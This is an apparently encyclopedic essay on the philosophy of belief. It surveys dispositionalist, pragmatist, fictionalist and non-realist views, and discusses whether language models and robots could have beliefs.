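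The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* reports that people usually take Ryle to have defended philosophical behaviourism, which analyses statements about the mind as statements about behaviour and tendencies to behave. Roderick Chisholm pointed out a well-known problem with that view in 1957. Suppose Geronimo believes that his aunt will arrive at the railway station in 25 minutes. He is disposed to go there only if he wants to meet her and has a rough idea of the way, so we cannot describe what his belief disposes him to do without mentioning his other mental states. But the skater's shudders and imaginings suggest that Ryle was not trying to describe belief in terms of outward behaviour alone.

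### What it takes to hate plaid dungarees

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has revived Ryle's approach and given conscious experience a larger part in it. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2002) starts from the "dispositional stereotype", the cluster of dispositions that people are apt to associate with a belief. On his account, to believe something is to match its stereotype closely enough in the respects that matter in the context.

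His example in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* is the belief that plaid dungarees are hideous. The stereotype for this belief includes three kinds of disposition:

- Behavioural dispositions, such as saying that they are hideous if asked, and refusing to wear them.
- Phenomenal dispositions, which are dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as revulsion at the sight of them.
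- Cognitive dispositions, which are dispositions to enter other mental states, such as thinking less of a friend's taste after seeing the friend in a pair.

These dispositions hold only if other things are equal. Someone who hates plaid dungarees may keep quiet when a sensitive friend shows off a new pair, and might even wear some to put off a suitor. Schwitzgebel doubts that any rule could distinguish such excusable exceptions from real departures from the stereotype, but it helps to ask how many situations the exception covers. Someone sparing a friend's feelings will speak freely once the friend has gone. Someone who praises plaid dungarees to everyone, with nothing to gain, probably doesn't hate them.

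Schwitzgebel thinks beliefs are like personality traits. To be an extravert is just to act, think and feel as extraverts typically do. Something in an extravert's brain produces this pattern, but a creature with the same pattern and completely different insides would be just as extraverted.

Explaining one belief by dispositions to form others may seem circular. In 2002, Schwitzgebel did not mind this, because he was not trying to replace talk of belief with talk of something else. He has since suggested that a method from David Lewis could in principle remove the circle. The method is to describe how all the cognitive states are connected with one another, with behaviour and with experience, and then replace each state's name with a variable. The result would begin something like "there are states X and Y such that someone in X feels revolted by plaid dungarees, and someone in both X and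 Y refuses them as a gift". It would define all the states together, using only terms for behaviour and experience. Nobody has written out such a description, and nobody could finish one, because the list of relevant dispositions has no end.

### Between believing and not believing

Because people can match a stereotype only partly, dispositionalists expect some cases in which a person neither quite believes something nor quite fails to believe it. Schwitzgebel describes a mother, Geraldine, whose teenage son smokes marijuana. She sincerely denies it, and over lunch she privately disapproves of a friend's parenting because the friend's daughter uses drugs. But she is afraid and suspicious when her son slouches home late with bloodshot eyes, and in some moods she would tell her therapist that he smokes marijuana.

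Geraldine is confident of one thing at lunch and of the opposite late at night. This is different from simply being unsure, as someone is about how a coin will land, because that person's confidence stays middling all along. Schwitzgebel thinks that once we have described how she would act, think and feel in each situation, there is no further fact about what she really believes.

Like Stich, Schwitzgebel thinks that the best description of someone can depend on why we are asking. In his example, a child has memorised for a test that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620, but is not sure whether the Pilgrims were religious refugees, warriors or American natives. We might say she believes that they landed there in 1620 if we are predicting her score in a quiz on dates, but hesitate in other contexts. Stich concluded that belief is unfit for science, whereas Schwitzgebel thinks this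 dependence on context makes the concept more useful. His view is compatible with attribution-independence, since the child's dispositions don't depend on anyone describing them.

Representationalists can explain Geraldine's case by saying that she has stored both claims about her son and that she retrieves different ones in different situations. Schwitzgebel's *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (2022) discusses a similar case, a man who sincerely defends the intellectual equality of men and women but is surprised when a woman says something intelligent in a meeting. Schwitzgebel thinks it doesn't help to say that the man believes both that women are equal and that they are inferior. To make sense of that, we would have to explain when he acts like an egalitarian and when he acts like a sexist, and in doing so we would already be describing his dispositions.

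*Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* (Moore and Botterill, 2023) questions whether such cases give dispositionalism an advantage. On the representationalist account, Geraldine has two stored states even while she is at work and not thinking about her son, and psychologists might be able to test this claim. If they found those states, the description of her dispositions would still be true, but it wouldn't explain why she has them. At present, the in-between cases mainly show that "does she believe it, yes or no?" is often a bad question.

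### Three reasons to stay on the surface

Schwitzgebel calls his view a kind of superficialism, on which whether someone believes something depends only on readily observed facts and not on deep inner architecture. Behaviourism and interpretivism are superficialist too. On those views, an object made of solid balsa wood would have a belief if it somehow always behaved just like a person who had that belief. Schwitzgebel counts conscious experience as part of the surface, so on his view the object would also need the right experiences.

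Schwitzgebel defends this position on intuitive, pragmatic and scientific grounds. For the intuitive defence, he imagines an alien whose inner workings are as different from ours as possible. It sees an online advertisement for plaid dungarees, recoils, and calls them by its word for ugly things. It would buy a pair only as a joke, and it feels and reasons just as a human who hated them would. He expects most people to say that the alien believes that plaid dungarees are hideous. He also imagines a creature built as much like us as possible that has none of these dispositions, and thinks we would say that it lacks the belief.

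Fodor could agree about both, since he did not tie belief to human brains and would not count a state as a belief if it never affected anything. The alien is a problem for him only if it has no inner state that represents dungarees as hideous, and intuitions about that version are less clear.

The pragmatic defence is that we care what people believe because we want to know what they will do, what conclusions they will draw and how they feel, and rarely because we are interested in their inner architecture. Suppose we used "belief" only for creatures with the usual human architecture, and "schmelief" for the same dispositions in creatures built differently. Trina believes that plaid dungarees are hideous, and Jordan schmelieves it. Anyone choosing a birthday present for either of them would want a word for what they have in common, and would need it for new acquaintances whose architecture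 they did not know. Schwitzgebel argues that this word would soon replace the other two, and that it means what we already meant, or should have meant, by "believe".

Fool's gold looks like gold but behaves differently when a jeweller hammers it. Trina and Jordan have all the same dispositions, so the fact that people distinguish gold from fool's gold is not a good objection to the view. The view also faces a practical difficulty, because nobody ever observes all of someone's dispositions. We see how people behave in some situations and guess how they would behave in others, and knowing how they work inside can improve the guess. A superficialist can therefore have good reason to look inside a machine, though only for evidence of what it would do or experience.

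Schwitzgebel's scientific defence is that an account of belief should not depend on details of human anatomy. If it did, we would have to conclude that aliens and artificial systems have no beliefs before finding out anything else about them.

### Whether the view ignores the mechanisms

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum object that superficialists describe the patterns that psychologists want to explain but don't explain them. If Smith has a stored representation that Linux is best, that would explain why what he says matches what he installs. The experiments on unconscious inference seem to show inner mechanisms of the sort that could explain such patterns.

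Schwitzgebel replies that even if some inner representation accompanies every belief, the representation is not the belief. For comparison, he imagines someone who insists that extraverts must have an internal switch set to "E", because otherwise nothing would explain their sociability. Psychologists can study extraversion and look for its actual causes without assuming that such a switch exists.

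He also thinks that stored representations explain less than they seem to. *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* raises what he calls the problem of causal specification. Smith may have stored that Linux is the best operating system, that it is better than Windows, that no other system is as good, and many similar claims. When he reaches for the USB stick, a representationalist has to say which of these representations caused him to do so. There might be an answer, and psychologists might find it, but we do not need it to understand what Smith did.

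It is less clear what Schwitzgebel would say if psychologists found the mechanism. In a 2016 blog post, *Dispositionalism vs Representationalism*, he wrote that he would abandon dispositionalism if someone found the architectural structure that people have when they believe that their daughter is at school. His later arguments give him no reason to do so, because the alien would lack that structure and he would presumably still call it a believer. The later position is more consistent, but it means that no discovery about human brains could count against his view.

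Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also object that dispositions are the wrong kind of thing to cause behaviour. Fragility alone does not break a glass. Something has to hit it, and the glass's physical structure explains why the blow breaks it. If mental representations explain Smith's behaviour in the same way, they argue, then dispositionalism has turned into representationalism.

In *Dispositionalism and Realism*, Bantegnie accepts that beliefs do not cause actions. On his view, refusing to wear a pair of dungarees is part of believing that they are hideous, not an effect of believing it. We can still say that someone refused them because she believed they were hideous, since not every "because" is causal. For example, seven is prime because only one and seven divide it, but this does not cause seven to be prime.

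Posłajko finds this comparison unhelpful because we can work out that seven is prime by reasoning alone, whereas it is contingent which belief explains an action. He thinks it simpler to suppose that "because" has its usual causal meaning when people explain what someone did. Ryle's brittle glass would be a better model for Bantegnie to use, because it is also contingent that the glass was brittle. But someone who hears that the glass was brittle can still ask what made it so, and the answer involves the mechanism.

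### Why experience matters

Schwitzgebel includes experience mainly because we care about it when we ask what people believe. We want to know whether a friend secretly dislikes our new partner's dungarees, not only whether she will say so. Suppose someone reliably calls plaid dungarees hideous and refuses to wear them, but feels delight whenever she sees a pair. Schwitzgebel thinks we would be reluctant to say that she finds them hideous. We would be more willing to attribute the belief to a paralysed person who has the right feelings, because the paralysis excuses the missing behaviour.

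A being with no experiences would match only part of the stereotype, however well it behaved. Schwitzgebel concludes that it could be at best a borderline case of a believer, like Geraldine, though for a different reason. Block's conversation machine is also not a full believer if it has no experiences, so Schwitzgebel does not need to add a rule against looking up answers in a table.

On a purely behavioural version of the view, the machine's lack of experience would not matter. Anything with the right behavioural dispositions would have beliefs, but we would still need to settle which behaviour counts. If belief required acting with a body in the world we share, a robot could have beliefs but a system that only produced text could not. If the right use of language were enough, both could. Schwitzgebel prefers his own version but has no strong objection to the behavioural one.

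The view is less superficial than its name suggests because it includes experience. We can often tell what other people are feeling, but Schwitzgebel expects no lasting agreement about whether machines feel anything, because every test relies on disputed assumptions about consciousness. If belief requires experience, it may be harder to find out whether a machine has beliefs than what is going on inside its network.

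### Belief* and the missing pills

To avoid waiting for an answer about consciousness, Schwitzgebel defines a second concept, belief*, pronounced "belief star". A system believes* that p if it has the right behavioural dispositions, together with cognitive dispositions that we can describe in terms of behaviour. Its experiences, if it has any, make no difference. He proposes that a language model believes* that p if it meets conditions like these:

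1. When someone asks it directly about p, it consistently answers that p.
2. It frequently brings in p when p is relevant to something else it is writing.
3. It rarely denies p or the obvious consequences of p, and rarely writes anything that a reader would take as an admission of ignorance about p.
4. When p and other things it believes* plainly imply q, and q matters to what it is about to write, it commonly writes q or enters a state that makes it easier to write q later.
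5. These dispositions are fairly stable unless it meets new evidence against p.

Schwitzgebel deliberately leaves the conditions imprecise, and he recommends attributing a belief* whenever a system matches them well enough for the purpose at hand. In March 2025, he thought that language models met them for common knowledge, such as the fact that Paris is the capital of France, but not in general.

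The conditions concern text, but they also work for a robot if we count its movements. Schwitzgebel imagines a nurse's assistant robot that has left a client's pills in the second drawer on the left. Someone moves them while the robot is away. If a nurse asks where the pills are, the robot names the drawer, as the first condition requires. When it is time for the client to take the pills, it goes straight to the drawer without searching, so it uses the claim in another task. If a visitor says there are no pills in the room, it corrects her. If it also believes* that the drawer is locked and that the nurse has the key, it asks the nurse for the key, which meets the fourth condition. It does all this as reliably the next morning as the night before, until it opens the drawer and finds it empty. Then it stops saying that the pills are there, asks whether somebody has moved them, and searches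 or calls for help.

The robot therefore believed* something false, which explains why it went to the wrong place. If we had predicted its movement from where the pills really were, we would have been wrong. A robot that named the drawer when asked, but searched the whole room whenever it needed the pills, would meet the first condition and fail the second. We can say all this without deciding whether the robot was surprised to find the drawer empty.

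Intentions could work similarly. *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* (Schwitzgebel, 2012) offers a dispositional account of desiring, intending, fearing and hoping as well as believing. On such an account, the robot's intention to bring the pills at eight would include dispositions to set off in time, take another route if the corridor was blocked and put off jobs that would make it late.

Posłajko is also a superficialist, but he would require more of a robot before calling it a believer. He describes a machine that can answer questions, argue for its answers and pursue aims that people set for it, roughly a chatbot combined with a robot vacuum cleaner. It has no plans or motivations of its own, so he suspects that its dispositions are too few and too thinly connected for real belief. This standard would probably exclude the nursing robot too. But it is not obvious why a system needs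 plans of its own to have a belief about where some pills are. A patient too apathetic to plan anything can still believe that the pills are in the drawer. Posłajko could reply that the patient has many other human dispositions. He also offers his proposal only as a preliminary one.

### Whether dispositions are real enough

In his book, Posłajko treats dispositionalism as a precedent for his own view that beliefs exist but are not fully real. Bantegnie objects that being a disposition does not make something unreal, and suggests two tests for whether beliefs are real.

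The first test, a question for psychologists, is whether the dispositions that make up a belief occur together in a law-like way. If people who call plaid dungarees hideous also reliably avoid them, recoil from them and think less of those who wear them, the belief that they are hideous is a natural property and not just a list of dispositions. The second test, which Bantegnie leaves to neuroscientists, is whether the same underlying basis produces the dispositions in every believer, as a shared molecular structure makes every lump of sugar soluble.

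Posłajko accepts that beliefs would have some claim to reality if they passed either test. He places the version with law-like clustering in the middle of the scale between realism and anti-realism, because it makes believers objectively similar without assuming anything about their internal workings. The version with a shared basis would be clearly realist if it could also explain how beliefs have objective content, though he wonders whether it would still be dispositionalism. He rejects both versions for lack of evidence, because he thinks anyone who says the dispositions cluster must show that they do.

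Schwitzgebel's own work gives reasons both to expect clustering and to doubt it. In 2002, he wrote that people who match part of a stereotype usually match other parts too, and that the stereotypes would have little use otherwise. But he has also warned psychologists against relying on questionnaires, because what people say about equality or their children's happiness may differ from how they live. The clustering may be tighter for beliefs about where the beer is than for beliefs about what matters in life, in which case only some beliefs would pass Bantegnie's first test.

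Schwitzgebel does not think beliefs have to pass it. He calls himself a realist with a light touch, and is content for belief to be an everyday category like fish, real enough even if not a natural kind. That makes it easier for him to count aliens and machines as possible believers. On Bantegnie's second test, by contrast, counting the alien as a believer would be evidence against the reality of belief, because its dispositions have a different basis from ours. On the first test it would not, since the same dispositions could cluster in creatures that work in different ways.

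## Pragmatism, fictionalism and beliefs that exist without being real

Dispositionalists require fairly little for a belief to be real. Other philosophers want to keep talking about beliefs, and saying true things about them, while giving up more of what realists claim. Some are pragmatists, who judge ideas by the difference they make in practice. Others think talk of belief is a useful fiction, or that beliefs exist but are not real.

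### Belief as readiness to act

Ninety years before Ryle, the Scottish philosopher Alexander Bain argued in *The Emotions and the Will* (1859) that belief has no meaning apart from action. Suppose someone needs to cross a frozen lake and says the ice will hold, but refuses to step on it. On Bain's view, they do not believe it will. The American philosopher Charles Peirce later wrote that pragmatism was little more than a consequence of this idea.

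In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), Peirce wrote that a belief settles a doubt by establishing a habit, or "rule of action". Two people who settle the same doubt by adopting the same rule have the same belief, even if believing it feels different to each of them. Peirce compared this to a tune, which remains the same tune when played in a different key.

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey (not the William Ramsey who wrote about neural networks with Stich) extended the idea to animals and to degrees of belief. In *Facts and Propositions* (1927), he wrote that we can say a chicken believes a kind of caterpillar is poisonous and mean only that it avoids eating such caterpillars because of unpleasant experiences. In *Truth and Probability* (1926), he showed how to measure the strength of a belief, using the example of a walker at a crossroads. She takes the road she thinks is probably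 right, then sees someone across the fields who would know the way. The farther she would go to ask, the less confident she is in her choice.

Let p be her confidence that she is on the right road, r the value to her of taking the right road, w the value of taking the wrong one, and c the cost of the detour. If she carries on, she can expect pr + (1 − p)w. If she asks, she is sure to take the right road and gets r − c. The detour is worth making as long as c is less than (1 − p)(r − w). So if c is the highest cost she would accept, then:

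p = 1 − c / (r − w)

If the wrong road would be worse by 10 units, and she would accept a detour costing up to 2, her confidence is 0.8.

This calculation assumes that we know what the walker wants, which is the difficulty Chisholm later raised for behaviourism. Ramsey proposed inferring a person's desires and degrees of belief together, from their choices among many bets. The method requires those choices to be consistent, and real people's choices often aren't.

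These early pragmatists kept most of what a realist wants. The walker has her degree of confidence whether or not anyone measures it, and it helps to explain where she goes. But they could not have accepted Fodor's version of the causal claim, that an inner state causes actions because of its content. For Ramsey, what a belief is about depends partly on which actions it leads to, so its content is not separate enough from those actions to cause them. The pragmatists' view leaves open whether believers form a natural kind.

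### Rorty, Brandom and Baker

Richard Rorty drew a more radical lesson from pragmatism. He thought of vocabularies as tools, and saw no more point in asking which one matches the mind than in asking whether a hammer is more accurate than a saw. In *Philosophy and the Mirror of Nature* (1979), he imagined the Antipodeans, people on a distant planet who know a great deal of neurology but have no concept of mind. When a child reaches for a hot stove, the mother cries out that the child will stimulate its C-fibres. The Antipodeans talk of believing and wanting, but it has never occurred to them that these are a special, mental kind of state, different from sitting down or having a cold. Visitors from Earth try to find out whether the Antipodeans really have minds, and Rorty thought nothing could settle the matter.

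Rorty accepted that things don't depend on our talking about them. He once remarked that, since it pays to talk about mountains, one of the obvious truths about them is that they were here before anyone talked about them. He could say the same about Smith's belief that Linux is the best operating system. He could also say that this belief causes Smith to install Linux, because we talk about beliefs partly to explain actions in this way. But he gave up the idea that beliefs form a natural kind, since he denied that the world comes already divided into kinds for our words to match. As with Stich's doubts about reference, neuroscientists could still ask whether a single state in Smith's brain causes both the installing and the nagging.

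Robert Brandom, who studied under Rorty, treats believing as a social standing. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), he argues that a person who asserts something takes on a commitment. If Smith asserts that Linux is the best operating system, others may ask him for reasons and hold him to what follows, for example that Linux is better than Windows. Everyone in a conversation keeps a kind of score of what the others are committed to and entitled to say. A parrot could learn to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red, but nobody could hold it to the consequence that the thing is coloured, so it would not have claimed anything.

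Different people keep different scores. In one of Brandom's examples, a defence lawyer calls a witness trustworthy, but the prosecutor thinks the witness is a pathological liar. The prosecutor can report that the lawyer believes, of a pathological liar, that he is trustworthy. The lawyer would never put it that way, because the prosecutor is describing the lawyer's commitment in terms of what the prosecutor takes to be true.

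Brandom therefore keeps only part of attribution-independence. Smith can be committed to a consequence that nobody has noticed, but commitments would not exist if people did not hold one another to them. Brandom also weakens the causal claim. Acknowledging a commitment can move Smith to act, but merely having one need not, just as owing money need not. Brandom does not rely on belief being a natural kind, although Zawidzki has used his ideas to argue that it is.

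A difficulty for this account is that people are committed to far more than they have in mind. Anyone who accepts the axioms of arithmetic is committed to all the theorems, including those nobody has proved. Brandom recognised that "belief" can mean either what someone would acknowledge or everything that follows from it, and he preferred to talk about commitments. But when we explain why Smith wiped Windows off his laptop, we usually want to know what he had in mind.

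Lynne Rudder Baker, who also accused eliminativists of refuting themselves, thought that beliefs are fully real but are not brain states. She defended this view, which she called practical realism, in *Explaining Attitudes* (1995). On her view, whether Smith believes that Linux is best depends on what he would do, say and think in various circumstances. The belief belongs to Smith, not to his brain. He needs a brain to have it, just as he needs legs to be a good dancer, but being a good dancer is not a state of his legs.

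Baker also thought that beliefs causally explain actions. Smith's belief explains why he wiped Windows if, in the circumstances, he would not have done it without the belief and was bound to do it with the belief. Both conditions can hold even if no separate state of his brain corresponds to the belief. Of the four claims that realists make, Baker gave up only the last, because she thought everyday explanations were reliable enough without a science of belief to support them. A representationalist would still want to know which facts about Smith make the two conditions true.

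### Belief as a metaphor

Fictionalists think that talk of beliefs is not literal description. Toon (2025), in *Defending mental fictionalism*, summarises a version from his book *Mind as Metaphor* (2023). In this version, we project public spoken and written language onto an inner world that does not exist. In *Fictionalism and intentionality*, he retells Sellars's story about Jones, the genius who taught his neighbours to talk about thoughts. Toon's Jones gives them metaphors instead of a theory. They learn to talk as if people had inner notebooks that held their memories and inner shopping lists that held their desires, though Jones makes it clear that these things are not really there.

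Toon borrows an account of metaphor from the philosopher Kendall Walton. If we say that George's money troubles are a heavy burden on him, we are playing a game in which problems are objects that people have to carry. We only pretend to say that he is carrying something. We actually assert the facts that make this pretence appropriate, for example that his account is overdrawn and he lies awake worrying about it. If he had just won the lottery, our statement would be false.

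Toon thinks belief attributions work the same way. When we say Tom believes that the train to Exeter leaves at 12.03, we pretend that he has an inner notebook with the time written in it. We assert that he behaves in ways that make this pretence appropriate. For instance, he runs for the platform at 12.02 and says "12.03" if someone asks him when it leaves. If he strolled to the waiting room instead, the attribution would be false. The notebook metaphor is less apt for a dog that knows where it lives, since the dog cannot tell anyone its address, but it still helps us predict where the dog will go.

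Toon therefore accepts that belief attributions can be true. He also accepts attribution-independence, because Tom would have the same beliefs if nobody were there to see how he behaved. Toon is thus less of a sceptic than the word "fiction" suggests, though he rejects the claim that beliefs are inner states that cause behaviour in virtue of their content. Parent (2024), in *Ontology After Folk Psychology; or, Why Eliminativists Should Be Mental Fictionalists*, prefers a version of fictionalism that treats belief attributions as true according to a story, much as "Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street" is true according to the Holmes stories.

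### Whether pretending requires beliefs

Critics of fictionalism, including Joyce in *Psychological fictionalism, and the threat of fictionalist suicide*, worry that it undermines itself. Treating something as a fiction apparently requires imagining it or making believe that it is so, and these are propositional attitudes too. Toon thinks this is a more serious problem than the similar charge against eliminativism. The eliminativist's claim that there are no beliefs does not posit any mental states, and the trouble supposedly comes from asserting it. But fictionalists also say that people treat beliefs as a fiction, so their theory itself seems to posit a mental state.

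Toon replies that pretending is something people do in public, according to social rules, and does not require any particular state of mind. Late in a long tour, an actor playing the inspector in J. B. Priestley's *An Inspector Calls* may be thinking about his plans for the weekend. He is still pretending to be the inspector, even though he is not imagining anything. He may even believe some of his lines, such as those about our responsibility for other people.

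The example shows that an actor can pretend without imagining, but it doesn't show that pretending requires no attitudes at all. If a hypnotist convinced the actor that he was the inspector, he could say the same lines without pretending. The difference seems to be that the ordinary actor knows he is in a play. Toon could reply that knowing this is also a pattern in the actor's behaviour, such as leaving the stage when the curtain falls. That would make the position coherent, but Toon admits that he has no theory of pretence, and without one it is hard to tell whether he could explain pretending without relying on mental states.

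Toon also has to explain why words on paper can represent things but states in the head cannot. He answers that our ordinary concept of representation applies to things like maps and sentences, which represent because of social conventions, and that there are no conventions about what is inside people's heads. If so, it makes no more literal sense to say that someone has a representation in their head than to say that the clouds are angry, though both can be useful metaphors. Fodor and Millikan would object that they are trying to explain a kind of representation that needs no conventions. Toon allows that someone may eventually explain it, but doubts that the states involved would be what we ordinarily mean by beliefs.

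Another doubt is whether people who say that Tom believes something are pretending, since most would deny it. *Folk psychology as collective imagination* (2025) is an attempt to develop Toon's proposal by treating the fiction as a shared practice that has become part of people's habits and surroundings. That could explain why individual speakers don't notice the fiction. But this account also relies on imagination, which Toon's reply was meant to do without.

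Foster (2025), in *From monkeys to infants*, challenges fictionalism with evidence about infants and monkeys, who cannot talk. If they can keep track of what others believe, they must do so without a metaphor drawn from written language. Toon could reply that infants and monkeys respond to the same patterns of behaviour that adults describe with the metaphor. Critics also doubt that we need the metaphor. According to *Mental fictionalism and the dangers of Cartesian apologia*, talk about the states we now call mental is much older and more widespread than the concept of mind, and people who talked about these states without that concept were in this respect like Rorty's Antipodeans.

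### Posłajko's minimal non-realism

Posłajko defends a view he calls minimal non-realism: beliefs exist, and many belief attributions are literally true, but beliefs are not real. He does not think that people are pretending when they attribute beliefs.

To show that beliefs exist, he uses a method from the philosopher Amie Thomasson, who thinks that most questions about what exists are easy. To find out whether there are tables, we first work out when the word "table" applies and then look for something it applies to. Likewise, Smith's conduct is enough for "believes that Linux is the best operating system" to apply to him, so there is at least one belief. The philosopher Stephen Schiffer argues in a similar way that numbers exist. If Mars has two moons, then the number of its moons is two, so there is at least one number.

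If existence is this easy to establish, it cannot be what realists and their opponents disagree about. Posłajko therefore takes another test for being real from David Lewis's theory of properties. For Lewis, a property is a set of possible things. The property of being a donkey is the set of all donkeys, including those that could have existed but never did. Any set counts, so there is also a property shared only by donkeys and the Eiffel Tower.

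Lewis thought that only a few of these properties are natural. Things that share a natural property are objectively similar and have causal powers in common. The properties in a finished fundamental physics would be perfectly natural. Other properties are natural to some degree, depending on how directly we could define them in terms of those. Nobody expects fundamental physics to include belief, so Posłajko asks only whether belief is natural enough to count as real. Money, for example, does not reduce neatly to physics, but economists can still use it to explain a good deal.

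Minimal non-realism consists of three claims:

1. Belief attributions do not track objective similarities between people, and the boundary between beliefs and other mental states is largely arbitrary.
2. Beliefs are not causally active.
3. There is no satisfactory way to naturalize content, as Fodor and Millikan tried to do.

Cases in which people's words conflict with their actions lend support to the claim about similarity. Suppose an engineer has calculated that a glass walkway is safe and sincerely says so, but hesitates to step onto it. If belief had objective boundaries, there should be a correct answer to whether she believes it is safe. Philosophers have given several answers, and some suspect that none is correct. Such cases are good evidence that the boundary of belief is vague. But they are weaker evidence that believers have nothing important in common, because many legitimate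 categories have vague boundaries.

Posłajko asks whether we need beliefs in order to give causal explanations of behaviour. He does not reject beliefs merely because the only fundamental causes might be physical, since hurricanes would fail that test too, and he does not accept them merely because historians mention beliefs when they explain what people did. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that if the state of Smith's neurons is enough to move his fingers, a mental property seems to contribute nothing to the movement. This argument also applies to hurricanes, so it is not a good reason to single out beliefs. Posłajko's argument about Smith's double, who has the same brain state but a different history, provides a better reason because it specifically concerns the content of beliefs.

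The claim about content relies on the problems that causal and biological accounts have with error and indeterminacy. Philosophers who think that content comes from conscious experience could fail to explain it in non-mental terms and still think that beliefs are real, so they would not accept this as a test.

Posłajko treats realism as a matter of degree, because a philosopher can accept some of the three claims and reject others. Unlike an eliminativist, he can say that he believes his own theory without contradicting himself. Of the four things that "beliefs are real" can mean, he accepts the two modest ones, including attribution-independence, and rejects the causal and natural-kind claims. He admits that the evidence is inconclusive, and prefers his view partly because it assumes less about how the mind works. That is a good reason not to assume that beliefs are real in his sense, but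 a weaker reason to conclude that they are not.

### Valves and predators

Some critics objected that Posłajko's test is unfair to belief, because many philosophers define belief by its function, while members of a natural kind seem to need a common inner nature. Posłajko replies that some kinds defined by their function pass the test and others fail it.

A valve is anything that controls a flow in a certain way. There are many types of valve, and he thinks there is nothing of substance to say about all of them beyond the definition. A predator is also defined by what it does, hunting other animals, but predators seem to have many other features in common. If biologists can learn surprising things about predators in general by studying some of them, then predators form a natural kind, even though a spider and a wolf are built very differently.

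To show that belief is more like being a predator, psychologists would have to find that people who believe the same thing share several features that do not follow from the meaning of "believe". Suppose they found that people who think Linux is the best operating system also remember its successes better than its failures, take longer to understand praise of Windows, and change their minds only after a certain amount of contrary evidence. If people with other beliefs showed similar patterns, whatever their personalities and desires, Posłajko would have to reconsider. He thinks nobody has found anything like this yet.

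Posłajko's imagined comparison concerns people who share a particular belief, such as that Linux is best. But representationalists mostly look for laws about belief in general, such as how people form beliefs or respond to inconsistency. They could discover such laws even if people who believe that Linux is best had little else in common, much as biologists can discover how memory works without finding that everyone who remembers Paris is alike. So belief could turn out to be a natural kind even if believing that Linux is best did not.

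### Hensel's two problems

Hensel thinks it was a mistake to turn the question of whether beliefs are real into a question about natural kinds, and he describes two problems with doing so.

He calls one of them the problem of disappearing substance. A realist describes what beliefs are like, and a sceptic shows that nothing fits the description. Another realist then replies, as Lycan did to the eliminativists, that the description was wrong but beliefs are still real. For example, when Stich and his colleagues argued that some neural networks contain no separate, sentence-like beliefs, the philosopher John Heil answered that beliefs need not be like that and that Fodor's theory is "not the only game in town".

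Hensel's other example concerns the everyday assumptions that a single stored belief guides both what people say and what they do, and that a person's beliefs are mostly consistent. J. Christopher Jenson has argued that no inner state is likely to satisfy both, so cognitive scientists should probably stop talking about beliefs. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum can answer by giving up the assumptions, since they already hold that a person may keep inconsistent beliefs in separate stores. Each concession may be reasonable, but if realists keep making them, their view will leave little for anyone to deny. Hensel points out that even Churchland, who thought that brains contain representations, could then count as a realist about belief.

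Posłajko replies that we should hold realists to the two features that made beliefs interesting, their propositional content and their role in causing behaviour. If no state has both, the sceptics are right, whatever else someone decides to call a belief. This standard limits how far realists can weaken their claim. It also seems to exclude Churchland, whose maps represent things but not as propositions.

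Hensel's other problem is disappearing reality. Philosophers used to expect natural kinds to have sharp boundaries, depend on the properties of smaller parts and fit into a single hierarchy. But many scientific categories fail these tests. Biologists, for example, use more than twenty concepts of species, which divide up animals and plants differently. Philosophers have therefore adopted looser standards, which require only that a kind support successful generalizations. But even someone who thinks all categories are human conventions expects the useful ones to support successful generalizations. So if belief met the looser standard, we still wouldn't know whether it was real or only a useful convention.

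Hensel illustrates this with the choleric personality, which Posłajko gave as an example of an arbitrary category. The category belonged to the theory that health and character depend on four bodily fluids. That theory dominated medicine for well over a thousand years, and doctors could use the category to make many predictions. Argon hardly reacts with anything, so there may be fewer useful generalizations about it than about choleric people. Yet we think argon is a real kind and the choleric personality is not.

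Posłajko replies that we can only go by the evidence we have. In his view, if even one of the many ways to make the word "belief" more precise keeps the connection with content and causes, and supports surprising generalizations, realists have the stronger case. He thinks none does so at present. In this reply he does not explain how successful generalizations would show that belief is more than a convention. Hensel's objection is less damaging to Posłajko's own negative conclusion, since a category that fails a loose test would presumably fail a strict one. But if argon is a real kind that supports few generalizations, finding few generalizations about belief does not show that belief is unreal.

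Hensel would prefer to return to Churchland's question of whether folk psychology is true as a theory. Posłajko objects that few philosophers still think it is like a scientific theory, and Hensel concedes that there is no agreed statement of what it claims. In practice, testing a theory of belief and asking whether belief is a natural kind require much of the same evidence, because both require us to know which generalizations about belief are true.

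### What ordinary speakers are committed to

Schwitzgebel also thinks that beliefs exist without being a deep feature of the mind, but he concludes that they are real enough. Posłajko disagrees with him mainly about what ordinary people assume. In Posłajko's view, they attribute beliefs on superficial evidence, such as what someone says and does, but then infer that an inner state causes this behaviour. If there are no such states, ordinary people are wrong about what beliefs are like, though not about who has them. Posłajko wants to keep this much of Churchland's idea that something is wrong with how we think about our minds.

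He relies partly on his view that "because" has its usual causal meaning when people explain actions. We say that a woman quit smoking because she believed it was affecting her health, just as we say that a fire started because the wiring was overloaded.

In *The Folk Are Doing Fine (But the Philosophers Are in Trouble)*, Kalis answers that this reads too much into ordinary speech. She follows Ryle, who said that people who talk about honesty as if it were a thing are not making a philosophical mistake, because they are not doing philosophy. They would happily accept a paraphrase. She suspects that if people do think of beliefs as inner causes, they got the idea from philosophers and psychologists, much as they have learned to say they are sad because their serotonin is low.

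Kalis also cites research on other languages and cultures. The linguist Anna Wierzbicka found words for knowing and wanting in every language she studied, but not words for believing and intending. Even words that seem to match can differ in meaning. According to the linguist Anna Gladkova, the Russian verb *sčitat'* suggests an opinion that someone has taken time to form, while the English "believe that" suggests a willingness to give reasons and reconsider. The anthropologist Matthew Carey studied communities in the High Atlas mountains of Morocco whose members usually explain a person's actions by pointing to other behaviour or to appearance, such as being unshaven, and seldom mention beliefs or intentions.

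This is good evidence that people can get along without much talk of beliefs. It does not show that they never think of one another as having beliefs, and Carey himself observes that we cannot understand even simple sentences without assuming that the speaker intends something. Posłajko welcomes the evidence because it weakens the argument that beliefs must be real since we could not predict one another without them. He maintains that Western speakers are committed to inner causes. He also suggests, though he admits this is speculation, that Kalis may have the history backwards, and that philosophy of mind flourished in the West because people there already believed in a hidden inner world.

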